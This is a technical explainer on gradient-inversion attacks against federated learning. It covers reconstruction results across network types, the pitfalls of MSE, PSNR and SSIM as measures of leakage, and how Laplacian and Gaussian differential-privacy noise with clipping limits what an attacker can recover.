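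They also attacked five modern classifiers on ImageNet photos, one photo at a time and with the label known. They got a partial result from Swin-T, traces of colour from two others, and almost pure noise from the remaining two. Swin-T and its successor SwinV2-T leaked far more after the researchers adapted them to 32 by 32 images, which the first layers have to shrink less.

An attack can fail because the gradient lacks the information or because the search is poor. To tell which, the researchers started the search from the private image itself, mixed with varying amounts of noise. For Swin-T, the search reached the original from any start. For three of the other classifiers, the result was only as good as the start, which suggests that the gradient added little. This is decent evidence against plain gradient matching, but they tested only one image in each setting and gave the attacker no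 learned knowledge of what photos look like. They acknowledge that GradViT, an attack that uses statistics from a separate pretrained network, has reconstructed 224 by 224 images from transformer gradients. Its developers found transformers more vulnerable than convolutional networks.

A bigger network does not always leak less, either. In *Analysing the Influence of Attack Configurations on the Reconstruction of Medical Images*, Dahlgaard, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022) tried to reconstruct single chest X-rays. On LeNet-5, with about 85,000 weights, the attack failed for between 5 and 27 of 100 images, depending on its settings. On ResNet-18, with about 14.5 million, it succeeded for all 20 images they tried. Small networks are a particular concern for hospitals, because *Practical Feasibility* warns that common medical set-ups, with small convolutional networks and low-resolution images,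 resemble the ones it found vulnerable.

### Local steps

In FedAvg, the server receives only the total change in a client's model weights after many training steps. Wang and colleagues trained with clients that each held 500 photos and made five passes in batches of 32, or 80 steps per round. An attacker has to simulate all 80 steps, which requires knowing the batch size, the learning rate and any optimizer features the client uses, such as momentum.

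Wang and colleagues' reconstructions became visibly worse after just two steps with one image each. They recovered one image from a single step on a batch of 16. They conclude that realistic FedAvg leaks very little. This is an extrapolation, because the multi-step updates they attacked came from far fewer images than the 500 a client would hold, but it is reasonable for this kind of attack given how quickly the results got worse.

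More local training doesn't always reduce leakage, though. When the client used the same few images at every step, extra passes seemed to increase what Wang and colleagues could recover, especially from ResNet-152. *SOMP* (2026) reports a text-recovery attack on the language model GPT-2 that still recovered 95.7% of the words after twenty local passes, compared with 99.1% after two. With a learning rate ten times smaller, recovery after ten passes was 99.8% instead of about 95%, presumably because the weights hardly moved. Text is easier to recover than images because every word comes from a fixed list, but these results show that local steps alone needn't destroy the information in an update.

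### Exact recovery from large batches

According to *ARES* (2026), attacks by a curious server usually work only for batches smaller than 64. In September 2026, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered images from much larger batches with the divide-and-subtract method from the previous section. The table gives the average percentage of a batch that they recovered exactly, without altering the network.

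| Images | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7 | 94.7 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 24.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 21.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9 | 88.1 | 26.8 |
| MNIST (digits) | 48.4 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

The method can start only if some neuron responds to only one image in the batch. If each neuron responded to a random half of the images, the chance of this at a batch of 100 would be about 1 in 10²⁸ per neuron. Real neurons split the images less evenly, and some respond only to unusual images, which tend to be darker than the rest. The attack recovers these images first. In one batch of 256, it recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images in successive passes, then stalled with 61 recovered. People with unusual images are therefore the most exposed, even when most of the batch is not recovered.

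The experiments covered a narrow case, in which a client sent one FedSGD gradient from a two-layer network whose first layer was fully connected, with 1,000 ReLU neurons. The abstract describes the network as "honestly trained", but the experiments used random starting weights. They therefore show that the server needn't tamper with the network to reconstruct images, but not whether reconstruction still works after training. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave FedAvg and convolutional first layers to future work.

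They didn't test noise either. Noise would probably weaken the attack a lot, because the attack accepts an image only if the bias gradients match a prediction, and any error in one subtraction carries over into the next.

*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) presents another attack, which can verify its own results. An attacker who reconstructs only a tenth of a batch correctly gains much less without knowing which records are right. This is a particular problem with tables of numbers, where a wrong record can look as plausible as a real one. The attack sets the first layer's weights and biases so that the neurons divide the space of possible inputs into slices. It then tests algebraically whether a slice contains exactly one record, and keeps dividing until it does.

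Diana and colleagues recovered exact records from large batches, mainly of tabular data. But the attack requires a malicious server, a fully connected ReLU layer and clients that send one gradient over their full batch, usually for several rounds, so the result isn't evidence of what a curious server could learn.

### Why the findings differ

Most of the disagreement comes from testing different setups. Wang and colleagues and *Practical Feasibility* searched for pixels, mostly in networks that begin with convolutions or small image patches. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi calculated the images directly from the gradients of a fully connected first layer. Both findings can be right, but the first setup is much closer to how people train image classifiers with FedAvg.

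The second may be closer to models for tabular data, which often begin with a fully connected layer. *Practical Feasibility* describes a Swedish pilot project in which two healthcare providers trained such a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that the weights might expose patient information, and the providers didn't extend the project.

Researchers still disagree about whether a failed attack shows that the information is missing from the gradients. *Practical Feasibility* argues that the gradients themselves are the main limit and that large improvements are unlikely without new sources of leakage, but its evidence covers only gradient matching. For networks with a fully connected first layer, the previous best passive attack recovered batches of at most about 65 images from 1,000 neurons. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi roughly doubled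 that batch size by applying better algebra to the same gradient. Failed attacks are therefore a better guide to what an attacker can do today than to what an update contains.

To compare defences, Wang and colleagues had to restore the conditions they had called unrealistic (one client, the first round, large starting weights and no momentum), because otherwise there would have been little leakage to prevent. Such a test shows how much noise helps in the worst case. In a FedAvg project with a pretrained ResNet, the same reconstructions might have failed without any noise.

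## How MSE and SSIM measure a reconstruction

To judge a defence, researchers run an attack and compare the rebuilt image with the original. Most report the mean squared error (MSE), which measures how far the pixel values are from the original's, or the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares patterns of light and dark. The two nearly always agree on good reconstructions. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of reconstruction attacks, found a correlation of 0.993 between SSIM and PSNR, the logarithmic form of MSE, when low-quality reconstructions were left out, but only 0.429 when they were included. Adding noise to gradients is meant to produce low-quality reconstructions, so the scores are least dependable for judging this defence.

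### MSE and PSNR

For an original image x and a reconstruction x′ with M pixel values each,

MSE = (1/M) × (sum over all i of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²),

where xᵢ and x′ᵢ are the values of pixel i in the two images. If every value is off by 0.1, the MSE is 0.01. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning*, call this a root mean square, but the formula they print has no root.

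The formula for the PSNR is

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(L² / MSE),

where L is the range of the pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, L is 1 and the formula shortens to −10 × log₁₀(MSE), which is how *MAUI* (2025) defines it. An MSE of 0.01 has a logarithm of −2, so the PSNR is 20 decibels. An error ten times smaller adds 10 decibels, and halving the error adds about 3.

Many images store pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Their MSE is 255², or 65,025, times larger than on a 0-to-1 scale, so 0.01 becomes about 650. PSNR is the same on both scales as long as L matches the pixel range, so it is safer to compare across papers.

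A few excellent reconstructions can raise the average PSNR a lot while hardly changing the average MSE. For example, if an attack recovers one image with an MSE of 0.001 and another with an MSE of 0.1, their PSNRs are 30 and 10 decibels, which average to 20. But their average MSE is about 0.05, which corresponds to a PSNR of only 13 decibels.

### SSIM

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, proposed SSIM because MSE treats all errors alike, whether or not they damage what a person sees in the picture. For a small window of the image, it is

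SSIM = (2μμ′ + c₁)(2cov + c₂) / ((μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂)).

The symbols mean the following:

- μ and μ′ are the average brightness of the window in the original and in the reconstruction.
- σ² and σ′² are the variances, the average squared distance of the pixels from their own mean. They measure contrast.
- cov is the covariance, the average of (xᵢ − μ)(x′ᵢ − μ′). It is large when the same pixels are brighter than average in both images.
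- c₁ = (0.01L)² and c₂ = (0.03L)² are small constants that keep the result stable when a window is very dark or flat.

The SSIM formula is a product of two fractions. The one with μ compares brightness, and the other compares contrast and pattern. Each equals 1 when the two images match in what it compares.

SSIM lies between −1 and 1, and according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021), only identical images reach 1. A value near 0 usually means the windows share no pattern, and a negative value means the pattern is reversed, as in a photographic negative.

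Standard SSIM slides a window of 11 by 11 pixels across the image, gives more weight to pixels near the window's centre, and averages the results. According to *DSSIM* (2022), a widely used Python library matches this method only if the user changes two settings. Some researchers use a single window for the whole image, which ignores where in the picture the contrast lies. Scores from different versions aren't strictly comparable.

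### A brighter copy

Take a window of four pixels with the values 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Its mean is 0.35 and its variance 0.0125. An attacker who recovers the pattern perfectly but makes every pixel 0.1 too bright gets 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The MSE is 0.01. The variance hasn't changed and the covariance equals it, so the second fraction of SSIM is exactly 1. The first is

(2 × 0.35 × 0.45 + 0.0001) / (0.35² + 0.45² + 0.0001) = 0.3151 / 0.3251 = 0.97.

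The table adds a copy that is 0.2 too bright and a plain grey patch with the correct mean.

| Reconstruction | MSE | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 0.1 too bright | 0.010 | 20.0 | 0.97 |
| Every pixel 0.2 too bright | 0.040 | 14.0 | 0.91 |
| Plain grey, 0.35 everywhere | 0.0125 | 19.0 | 0.07 |

Doubling the brightness shift makes the MSE four times as large but lowers SSIM only slightly. The grey patch contains nothing of the image, yet it has a lower MSE than the copy that is 0.2 too bright. The copy has the higher SSIM, and a person would also judge it the better reconstruction.

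Wang, Bovik and colleagues damaged a photo of boats in five ways, each giving an MSE of 210 on the 0-to-255 scale, or a PSNR of about 25 decibels. SSIM, however, was 0.99 for shifted brightness, 0.92 for stretched contrast, 0.77 for scattered black and white specks, 0.71 for blur and 0.69 for heavy JPEG compression.

SSIM penalizes brightness changes much more in dark areas. Its brightness term depends on the relative difference between the means, so a shift of 0.1 barely lowers the score of a mid-grey window but greatly lowers that of a black one. If a window is entirely black and the attacker rebuilds it as a uniform 0.1, SSIM is 0.0001 / 0.0101, or about 0.01. Handwritten digits and X-rays have large black areas, and making those areas slightly grey can lower the average score while a digit remains perfectly readable. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) shows that two images made of very fine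 dots can also look the same to a person and still score close to zero.

### When PSNR prefers the wrong image

Brightness errors are common in some attacks. *LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), an attack by a malicious server, recovered images only up to a brightness factor and then scaled each one so that its brightest value was 1. The brightest value in one original image was 0.78, so its reconstruction showed the right picture but was too bright.

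In one experiment, each reconstruction was matched to the image in the batch with the best score. For one reconstruction, the wrong image had a higher PSNR (16.45 decibels) than the right one (12.04), while SSIM was 0.17 for the wrong image and 0.88 for the right one. In a batch of 100 images, matching by PSNR usually got between two and five wrong, and matching by SSIM did not have this problem.

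SSIM was also higher for a correct reconstruction (0.91) than for a failed one that mixed several images (0.67), while PSNR was higher for the failed one (15.49 decibels against 13.56). The failed reconstruction's SSIM is still above 0.5, the threshold Zhao, Sharma and colleagues use to count an image as leaked. They avoid counting such failures by also requiring that only one image activated the neuron. SSIM does better in these examples partly because the errors are brightness shifts, which it was designed to tolerate. It has less of an advantage on the speckle that noise in a gradient tends to leave in the image.

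### What a failed reconstruction scores

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what an attacker would score with no gradient. For MSE, the best blank image has the original's mean brightness everywhere, and its MSE equals the original's variance. If the original's brightness is evenly spread, this is the grey square from earlier, with a PSNR of about 11 decibels. An unrelated image with the same spread adds its own variance to the error, which doubles the MSE and lowers the PSNR to 7.8 decibels. Guessing therefore gives a PSNR of roughly 8 to 11 decibels, depending on the images. In the *SoK* benchmark, DLG had an MSE of about 0.08, a PSNR of about 11 decibels and an SSIM of 0.03 to 0.04, which is what a grey square would score.

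*Federated Art Chase*, an October 2026 tutorial by Perifanis and Pavlidis, included such baselines. Its data came from Quick, Draw!, a public collection of doodles. A client with five private sketches took one training step on the last layer of a pretrained network, and a curious server tried to rebuild the sketches from the update. The server first worked out the classes, then started its search from a public sketch of each class. Perifanis and Pavlidis calculated SSIM with a single window.

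| Compared with the private sketch | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Its reconstruction | 8.65 | 0.130 |
| Reconstructions of the other classes | 8.24 | 0.055 |
| A blank black canvas | 10.41 | 0.000 |

The attack beat both baselines on SSIM but did worse than a black canvas on PSNR, because a sketch consists of thin white lines on black. If the lines cover a tenth of the canvas, a black canvas is wrong on that tenth and has an MSE of 0.1, which is a PSNR of 10 decibels. A perfect copy of the lines, shifted so that it no longer overlaps the originals, is wrong both where the lines should be and where it puts them. Its MSE is 0.2, which is a PSNR of 7 decibels.

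The reconstructions were clean, typical shapes rather than the client's drawings. For example, the private "triangle" was a single diagonal stroke, but the server reconstructed a proper triangle, and the SSIM between the two was 0.010. The search had still matched the gradient almost perfectly. This was possible because the last layer's gradient depends on a sketch only through 1,280 features, and many different sketches produce nearly the same features.

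Perifanis and Pavlidis take the gap between 0.130 and 0.055 as a sign that the reconstructions contain some structure from the private images, such as the outer loop of the circle. This may be too generous, because they compared mismatched pairs only across classes, and some of the gap could come from any two circles looking alike. An average over five sketches is also not very reliable. Other people's sketches of the same class would be a better baseline.

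Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, used randomly chosen photos from the same class and random noise as baselines. The photos averaged a PSNR of 7.7 decibels and an SSIM of about 0.07, and the noise averaged 6.5 decibels and 0.006.

Average scores can also leave out failed reconstructions. Wei and colleagues average their scores only over successful reconstructions and report the success rate separately. On handwritten digits, their own attack succeeded on every image with an average SSIM of 0.99, while DLG succeeded on 69% with an average of 0.985. Judged by SSIM alone, the two attacks would seem almost equally good. Similarly, a defence might stop most reconstructions without changing the average score of the rest.

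### Constants for the wrong pixel range

The constants in SSIM depend on L. For pixels between 0 and 1, c₁ is 0.0001 and c₂ is 0.0009, while for pixels between 0 and 255 they are about 6.5 and 58.5. If software applies the larger constants to pixels between 0 and 1, they outweigh the other terms in the formula and push every score towards 1. A black image compared with a white one should score 0.0001, but with the wrong constants it scores 6.5 / 7.5, or 0.87.

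This would explain some puzzling published numbers. *Is Diffusion Model Safe?* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an MSE of 0.2214, a PSNR of 6.5478 and an SSIM of 0.9851 for DLG on a noisy gradient. The PSNR matches the formula for that MSE with L = 1, so the pixels seem to lie between 0 and 1. This PSNR is lower than that of two unrelated images, but the SSIM is that of a nearly perfect copy.

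With the right constants, both can't be true. Each fraction in SSIM can be rewritten as 1 minus an error:

- brightness: 1 − (μ − μ′)² / (μ² + μ′² + c₁)
- contrast and pattern: 1 − V / (σ² + σ′² + c₂),

where V is the variance of the pixel differences. The MSE of the window is (μ − μ′)² + V. For pixels between 0 and 1, μ² + μ′² is at most 2 and σ² + σ′² is at most 0.5, so the MSE can't exceed about 2.5 × (1 − SSIM). Averaging over windows doesn't change this. An SSIM of 0.9851 would therefore limit the MSE to about 0.04, less than a fifth of the published value.

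If SSIM is computed on 0-to-1 images with the constants for 0-to-255 images, an MSE of 0.2214 would give an SSIM between about 0.967 and 0.996, depending on how much of the error is a difference in average brightness. Suppose the original has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.05, and the reconstruction has a mean of 0.6, a variance of 0.0814 and no pattern in common with it. The MSE is 0.09 + 0.05 + 0.0814 = 0.2214. The SSIM is 0.985 with the 0-to-255 constants and 0.005 with the correct 0-to-1 constants.

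Another pair in the same paper, an MSE of 0.2317 with an SSIM of 0.9662, also fits the wrong constants. This explanation is still an inference from the published numbers, and Meng and colleagues may have made some other mistake. If it is right, their SSIM is little more than a rescaled MSE that counts brightness differences about nine times as heavily as other errors, whereas SSIM is meant to give more weight to structure than to brightness. Anyone who looked only at the SSIM column would conclude that the noise had done nothing, although the MSE shows that the attack failed.

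### Recognizable images with poor scores

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) is designed to be closer to human judgment. It runs both images through a neural network trained to recognize objects and measures how far apart the network's internal features are. A lower score means a closer match. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, random noise scored 1.41 against a photo and another photo of the same class scored 0.63, so LPIPS needs baselines too. Scores also depend on the network used. *MAUI*, for instance, uses AlexNet.

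LPIPS agrees with human judgments somewhat better than SSIM does, but not well. In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) asked five people about each reconstruction. For everyday objects, people chose the class from a list of 20. For faces, they said whether the original and the reconstruction showed the same person. Sun and colleagues then ranked 14 classifiers by how much they leaked, once using these answers and once using each score.

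In a test on CIFAR-100 with the attack of Geiping and colleagues, SSIM's ranking of classifiers had a rank correlation of 0.29 with people's ranking, and LPIPS's had 0.40, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. At 0.29, SSIM puts about 65% of pairs of classifiers in the same order as people do, compared with 50% expected by chance. A classifier that looks safer by SSIM may therefore leak more information that people can recognize. Sun and colleagues also trained a network on the human answers, and its ranking was much closer to people's.

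Pixel errors are particularly unreliable for handwritten digits. In *Mixing Gradients in Neural Networks as a Strategy to Enhance Privacy*, Eloul, Silavong and colleagues found partly readable digits whose MSE was as high as that of pure noise, or higher. For digits, they instead compare where the edges are in the original and reconstructed images, and divide the result by the distance between random noise and a black image. In their examples, digits started to emerge at about 0.6 and nothing was visible above 0.8. These thresholds are rough because they come from looking at a sample of reconstructions. For faces, which fill more of the image, they found MSE reasonable.

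An attacker may also learn what a photo shows without recovering its pixels. Yue and colleagues rebuilt photos by matching gradients, then used a generative model, given the class, to produce a realistic image close to that result. To measure how much of the meaning survived, they used a classifier that labels a photo with tags such as "beak", "snow" or "daytime". They divided the number of tags shared by the original and the reconstruction by the number of tags that appeared for either one.

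| Reconstruction | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM | Tag overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, gradient matching | 20.8 | 0.836 | 0.250 |
| Robin, after the generative model | 15.3 | 0.285 | 0.600 |
| Butterfly, gradient matching | 21.3 | 0.900 | 0.312 |
| Butterfly, after the generative model | 13.9 | 0.334 | 0.579 |
| Random photo of the same class | 7.7 | about 0.07 | 0.248 |

The generative model lowered the robin's SSIM from 0.836 to 0.285, yet its reconstruction showed a robin of similar size, colour and posture in a similar season. Knowing the class can't fully explain this similarity, because a random photo of the same class shared far fewer classifier tags with the original. But tags are a crude measure. The blurrier robin from gradient matching had about the same tag overlap as a random photo, although it was clearly closer to the original. The classifier also found a shoe in a picture of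 a dog.

Tags also can't identify a person. Yue and colleagues list faces among their failures because the generated faces did not reveal anyone's identity. Other attacks recover more of a face. At one noise level, Meng and colleagues could still see that a rebuilt face was a smiling man with glasses, although the MSE was about 0.07, or 11.6 decibels, hardly better than that of a grey square.

For medical images, a score can overstate or understate how much an attack reveals about the diagnosis. Suppose a chest X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels shows a suspicious spot that measures 20 by 20 pixels and is 0.3 brighter than its surroundings. A reconstruction that is perfect except for the missing spot has an MSE of about 0.00014, or a PSNR of 39 decibels, even though it lacks the one detail that matters for the diagnosis. An attack can also recover an image's label, which may be the diagnosis, even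 when the reconstructed picture is useless. In the Quick, Draw! study, the server recovered all five private labels, although its search for them depended on a well-chosen setting and a simple sign rule found only four. MSE and SSIM do not measure this leak because they compare only the images.

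## How Laplacian noise on a gradient works

A client that uses Laplacian noise adds a small random error to every entry of its gradient before sending it. The errors are zero on average and partly cancel when the server combines many updates, so training can continue. An attacker who works from one update has much less to average over, so the reconstruction is speckled or fails.

Differential privacy describes this protection formally, as a limit on what any attacker could learn. This limit depends on the largest change that any image could make to the gradient, while the pixel error of a reconstruction depends on how strongly one particular image affected it. Noise may therefore make an image unrecoverable even when the limit is too weak to be meaningful.

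### The Laplace distribution

The Laplace distribution has the density

f(x) = (1 / 2b) × e^(−|x| / b).

The Laplace distribution peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides, and the scale b sets its width. Draws have an average absolute value of b and a variance of 2b², so the standard deviation is about 1.41b. A variance of 0.01 therefore means b = √0.005, or about 0.071.

The Laplace distribution has more very small and very large values than a normal distribution of the same variance. At a variance of 0.01, half the draws are smaller than 0.05 in size, but one in 1,000 is larger than 0.49. A normal draw is that large only about once in a million.

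Some papers give the scale of the noise and others give the standard deviation or the variance, so readers can misread an unlabelled number. A scale of 0.01 means a variance of 0.0002, so mistaking the scale for the variance overstates the variance by a factor of 50. Even the paper that introduced the method, *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006), calls the scale the standard deviation.

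### Clipping and adding the noise

Before adding noise, the client limits the size of its gradient, and it can measure that size in two ways. The L1 norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values. The L2 norm is the ordinary length, the square root of the sum of their squares. The client then goes through these steps:

1. It computes the gradient g and its norm.
2. If the norm exceeds a fixed limit C, it multiplies every entry by C divided by the norm. This is clipping, and it keeps the gradient's direction.
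3. It draws a separate random number from the Laplace distribution for each entry and adds it.
4. It sends the result.

The two-pixel model from the earlier sections had the gradient (−0.1, −0.4), with an L1 norm of 0.5 and an L2 norm of 0.41. Clipping it to an L1 norm of 0.25 halves it to (−0.05, −0.2). With b = 0.1, the client might draw noise of 0.03 and −0.12 and send (−0.02, −0.32). A client that uses FedAvg can clip and add noise to its change in weights in the same way.

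### Epsilon and the scale of the noise

A client's method satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of possible images and every message the client could send, the message is at most e^ε times as likely with one image as with the other.

If an attacker initially considers the two images equally likely, the message can make them at most 52.5% sure of the right one when ε is 0.1, 73% when ε is 1, and 99.995% when ε is 10. This limit holds for every attack, because nothing an attacker computes from the message can weaken the guarantee (*How to DP-fy ML*, 2023).

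The scale b follows from the density. Take one gradient entry that would be g for one image and g′ for the other, and suppose the client sends the value y. The ratio of the two densities at y is

e^(−|y − g| / b) / e^(−|y − g′| / b) = e^((|y − g′| − |y − g|) / b).

The distances from y to g and from y to g′ differ by at most |g − g′|, so the ratio is at most e^(|g − g′| / b). The client draws the noise independently for each entry, so the ratios multiply and the exponents add. For the whole gradient, the ratio is at most e^(Δ / b), where Δ is the L1 norm of the difference between the two gradients.

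The L1 sensitivity, Δ₁, is the largest L1 difference that any pair of images can cause. The guarantee is then

ε = Δ₁ / b, or equivalently b = Δ₁ / ε.

Dwork and colleagues derived this for a trusted organisation that answers questions about a database. In federated learning, the client adds the noise itself, since it may not trust the server. If it clips gradients to an L1 norm of 0.25, two clipped gradients can differ by up to 0.5, when they point in opposite directions. An ε of 1 therefore needs b = 0.5, which is larger than either entry of the toy gradient.

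That calculation assumes that one image replaces another. Some researchers instead compare a dataset with the same dataset minus one image. The difference is then at most C instead of 2C, so the same noise gives half the ε. *How to DP-fy ML* warns readers to check which comparison a paper uses before comparing its ε with another paper's.

The client also has to decide whether to protect single images or its whole dataset. If it clips each of 100 images' gradients separately and then averages them, replacing one image changes the average by at most 2C/100, so b can be 100 times smaller for the same ε. But that ε applies to one image, and for 100 scans of the same patient together it is 100 times larger. If the client clips only the finished update, ε covers its whole dataset, but it has to add the full amount of noise.

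Each round adds to the total ε. With the simplest accounting, 100 rounds at an ε of 1 give a total ε of 100, and tighter accounting lowers that somewhat. An attacker who can match 100 noisy copies of the same gradient can average them and cut the noise variance by a factor of 100. To keep the total ε fixed over those 100 rounds, the client has to make b 100 times larger, which raises the variance 10,000-fold. *Differentially Private Filtering* (2012) points out that this growth in noise stops an adversary from averaging it away. A client that uses the same small b in every round doesn't have this protection.

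### Why noise needs clipping

Without clipping, there is no known Δ₁ and therefore no ε, because a neural network's gradient can in general be arbitrarily large or have a limit that nobody knows how to calculate. Suppose one entry is close to 0 for ordinary images but 5 for an unusual one. With b = 0.071, a message with 5 in that entry can be e^70 times as likely to come from the unusual image, so the server can immediately identify the kind of image that most needs protection.

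Clipping also has to come before the noise. In its tests, *Breaking the Privacy Promise* added Gaussian noise to the gradients and then clipped the result to a norm of 4. This clipping shrinks the gradient and the noise by the same factor, so a very large gradient is as recognisable as it was before clipping. Such a test can still show whether a particular attack recovers the images, but the noise gives no formal privacy guarantee.

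### A million weights

Most training software clips by the L2 norm, which limits the L1 norm only loosely. With n weights, the L1 norm can be up to √n times the L2 norm. For example, suppose a network has a million weights and the L2 limit is 1. A gradient with 0.001 in every entry is within the limit, since a million times 0.001² is 1, but its L1 norm is 1,000. The gradient with −0.001 in every entry is also within the limit, and the L1 distance between the two is 2,000.

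Laplacian noise with a variance of 0.01 has b = 0.071, so ε is 2,000 / 0.071, or about 28,000. This limits the ratio of two probabilities to e^28,000, which is too large to guarantee any useful privacy. An ε of 1 would need b = 2,000, two million times the size of each entry in the example.

Clipping by the L1 norm instead doesn't solve the problem. With an L1 limit of 1, the sensitivity is 2 and ε falls to about 28, but the entries of the evenly spread gradient become 1,000 times smaller (0.000001) while the noise stays the same.

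This effect is visible in training. In *Lap2*, Mohammady, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to read handwritten digits, comparing Laplacian noise with L1 clipping, Gaussian noise with L2 clipping, and their own method, which combines Laplacian noise with L2 clipping (last column). The figures are percentages of digits classified correctly.

| ε | Gaussian, L2 clipping | Laplacian, L1 clipping | Laplacian, L2 clipping |
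|---|---|---|---|
| 3.42 | 97.3 | 51.8 | 96.8 |
| 0.88 | 96.1 | 16.4 | 93.3 |
| 0.13 | 87.4 | 10.4 | 79.0 |

Guessing would score about 10%. The network had only about 26,000 weights, so √n was about 160, but L1 clipping with Laplacian noise still made the network nearly useless at an ε below 1.

### Why Gaussian noise needs less

Gaussian noise comes from the normal distribution. Its density falls off so steeply that the ratio between the two probabilities can grow without limit for messages far from both gradients. No finite ε holds for every message, so researchers allow a small failure probability, usually written δ, and call the weaker guarantee (ε, δ)-differential privacy. *How to DP-fy ML* recommends a δ much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

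In return, the noise depends on the L2 sensitivity Δ₂, the largest L2 difference that any pair of images can cause. For ε below 1, the classical formula for the standard deviation is

σ = Δ₂ × √(2 ln(1.25 / p)) / ε.

With an L2 limit of 1, Δ₂ is 2 regardless of how many weights the network has. For an ε just under 1 and a p of 0.00001, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation σ of about 9.7, while Laplacian noise with b = 2,000 has a standard deviation of about 2,800.

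For a single number, Laplacian noise is better than Gaussian noise because it needs less variance. With a sensitivity of 1 and an ε near 1, its variance is 2, compared with about 23 for Gaussian noise by the classical formula. When a difference of the same L2 length spreads evenly over n entries, the Laplacian variance per entry has to rise to 2n, while the Gaussian variance stays at about 23. Gaussian noise is therefore better from about a dozen entries. *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy* (2025) derives the boundary analytically.

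Part of this gap comes from the stricter guarantee. The ε of 28,000 describes a message in which the noise in all million entries favours the same image, which practically never happens. Usually the entries favour different images, and their effects mostly cancel. *A Central Limit Theorem for Differentially Private Query Answering* (2021) shows that in high dimensions, noise from very different distributions behaves like Gaussian noise.

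Laplacian noise of scale b protects a difference spread evenly over many entries about as well as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of b. The Laplacian noise has a standard deviation of 1.41b, so it needs twice the variance for the same protection. If the client accepts a p of 0.00001, the ε for Laplacian noise with a variance of 0.01 drops from 28,000 to a little over 500. The exact formula in *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2026) gives an ε of about 280 for Gaussian noise of the same variance, but both values are too large to be useful guarantees.

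Mohammady and colleagues use the same relaxation to combine Laplacian noise with L2 clipping. They add up the privacy loss entry by entry, using a fixed list of entry sizes that covers the worst case for any clipped gradient. Their method was less accurate than Gaussian noise at every ε on the digits but more accurate on a large pretrained image classifier, with 98.18% against 96.90% at an ε of 0.5. The second result is hard to reconcile with the high-dimensional result, and they report no margins of error for the comparison. They acknowledge that their bound becomes looser when it sums over millions of weights, so they recommend the method mainly for small and medium-sized networks.

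### From noise to pixel error

Large values of ε do not mean that an attack will succeed. For one image and a fully connected layer, the pixel error follows from a short calculation. As in the earlier division method, neuron j has an error signal δⱼ, and its gradient entry for pixel i is δⱼxᵢ. With noise, the client sends

yⱼᵢ = δⱼxᵢ + noise.

Suppose the attacker knows the error signals. Each neuron then provides its own noisy measurement of the same pixel, and the least-squares estimate combines them, giving more weight to neurons with larger error signals:

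x̂ᵢ = (sum over j of δⱼyⱼᵢ) / ‖δ‖²,

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the list of error signals, the square root of the sum of their squares. For instance, two neurons with error signals of 0.06 and 0.08 have ‖δ‖ = 0.1. For a pixel of 0.8, their true gradient entries are 0.048 and 0.064. If the noise is 0.010 and −0.005, the client sends 0.058 and 0.059. The estimate is (0.06 × 0.058 + 0.08 × 0.059) / 0.01 = 0.82.

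The error in the estimate is the sum of δⱼ times the noise, divided by ‖δ‖². The variance of that sum is ‖δ‖² times the noise variance, and dividing by ‖δ‖² squares to ‖δ‖⁴. The expected error per pixel is therefore

MSE = noise variance / ‖δ‖² = 2b² / ‖δ‖².

The table shows the results for ‖δ‖ = 0.1. The SSIM column is for a window with moderate contrast (a variance of 0.02). Independent noise doesn't change the covariance between the reconstruction and the original, but it adds the MSE to the reconstruction's variance, so SSIM is about (2 × 0.02 + 0.0009) / (2 × 0.02 + 0.0009 + MSE).

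| Noise variance | Scale b | MSE | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |

The image is clear with some speckle in the first row, and nothing is visible in the last. Guessing mid-grey for every pixel never gives an MSE above 0.25, because no pixel between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. At a variance of 0.01, the estimate is therefore worse than a mid-grey guess that ignores the gradient. An attacker can avoid this by pulling the estimate towards grey, so a measured MSE usually levels off instead of rising to 1.

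SSIM drops first in smooth areas. In a window with a variance of 0.001, such as a patch of sky, even the smallest noise in the table lowers SSIM to about 0.2.

The formula depends only on the variance, so Gaussian noise of the same variance gives the same MSE. An attacker who uses the shape of the Laplace distribution can do better than least squares.

### Finding the error signals

In practice, the attacker has to estimate the error signals from noisy gradients. The exact method from earlier, which divides a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient, becomes much less accurate because noise also changes the divisor. In the earlier example, the input (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) with an error signal of 0.05 gave the weight gradient (0.01, 0.04, 0.025) and the bias gradient 0.05. If noise changes these to (0.02, 0.03, 0.03) and 0.03, the division returns about (0.67, 1, 1) instead of the original input.

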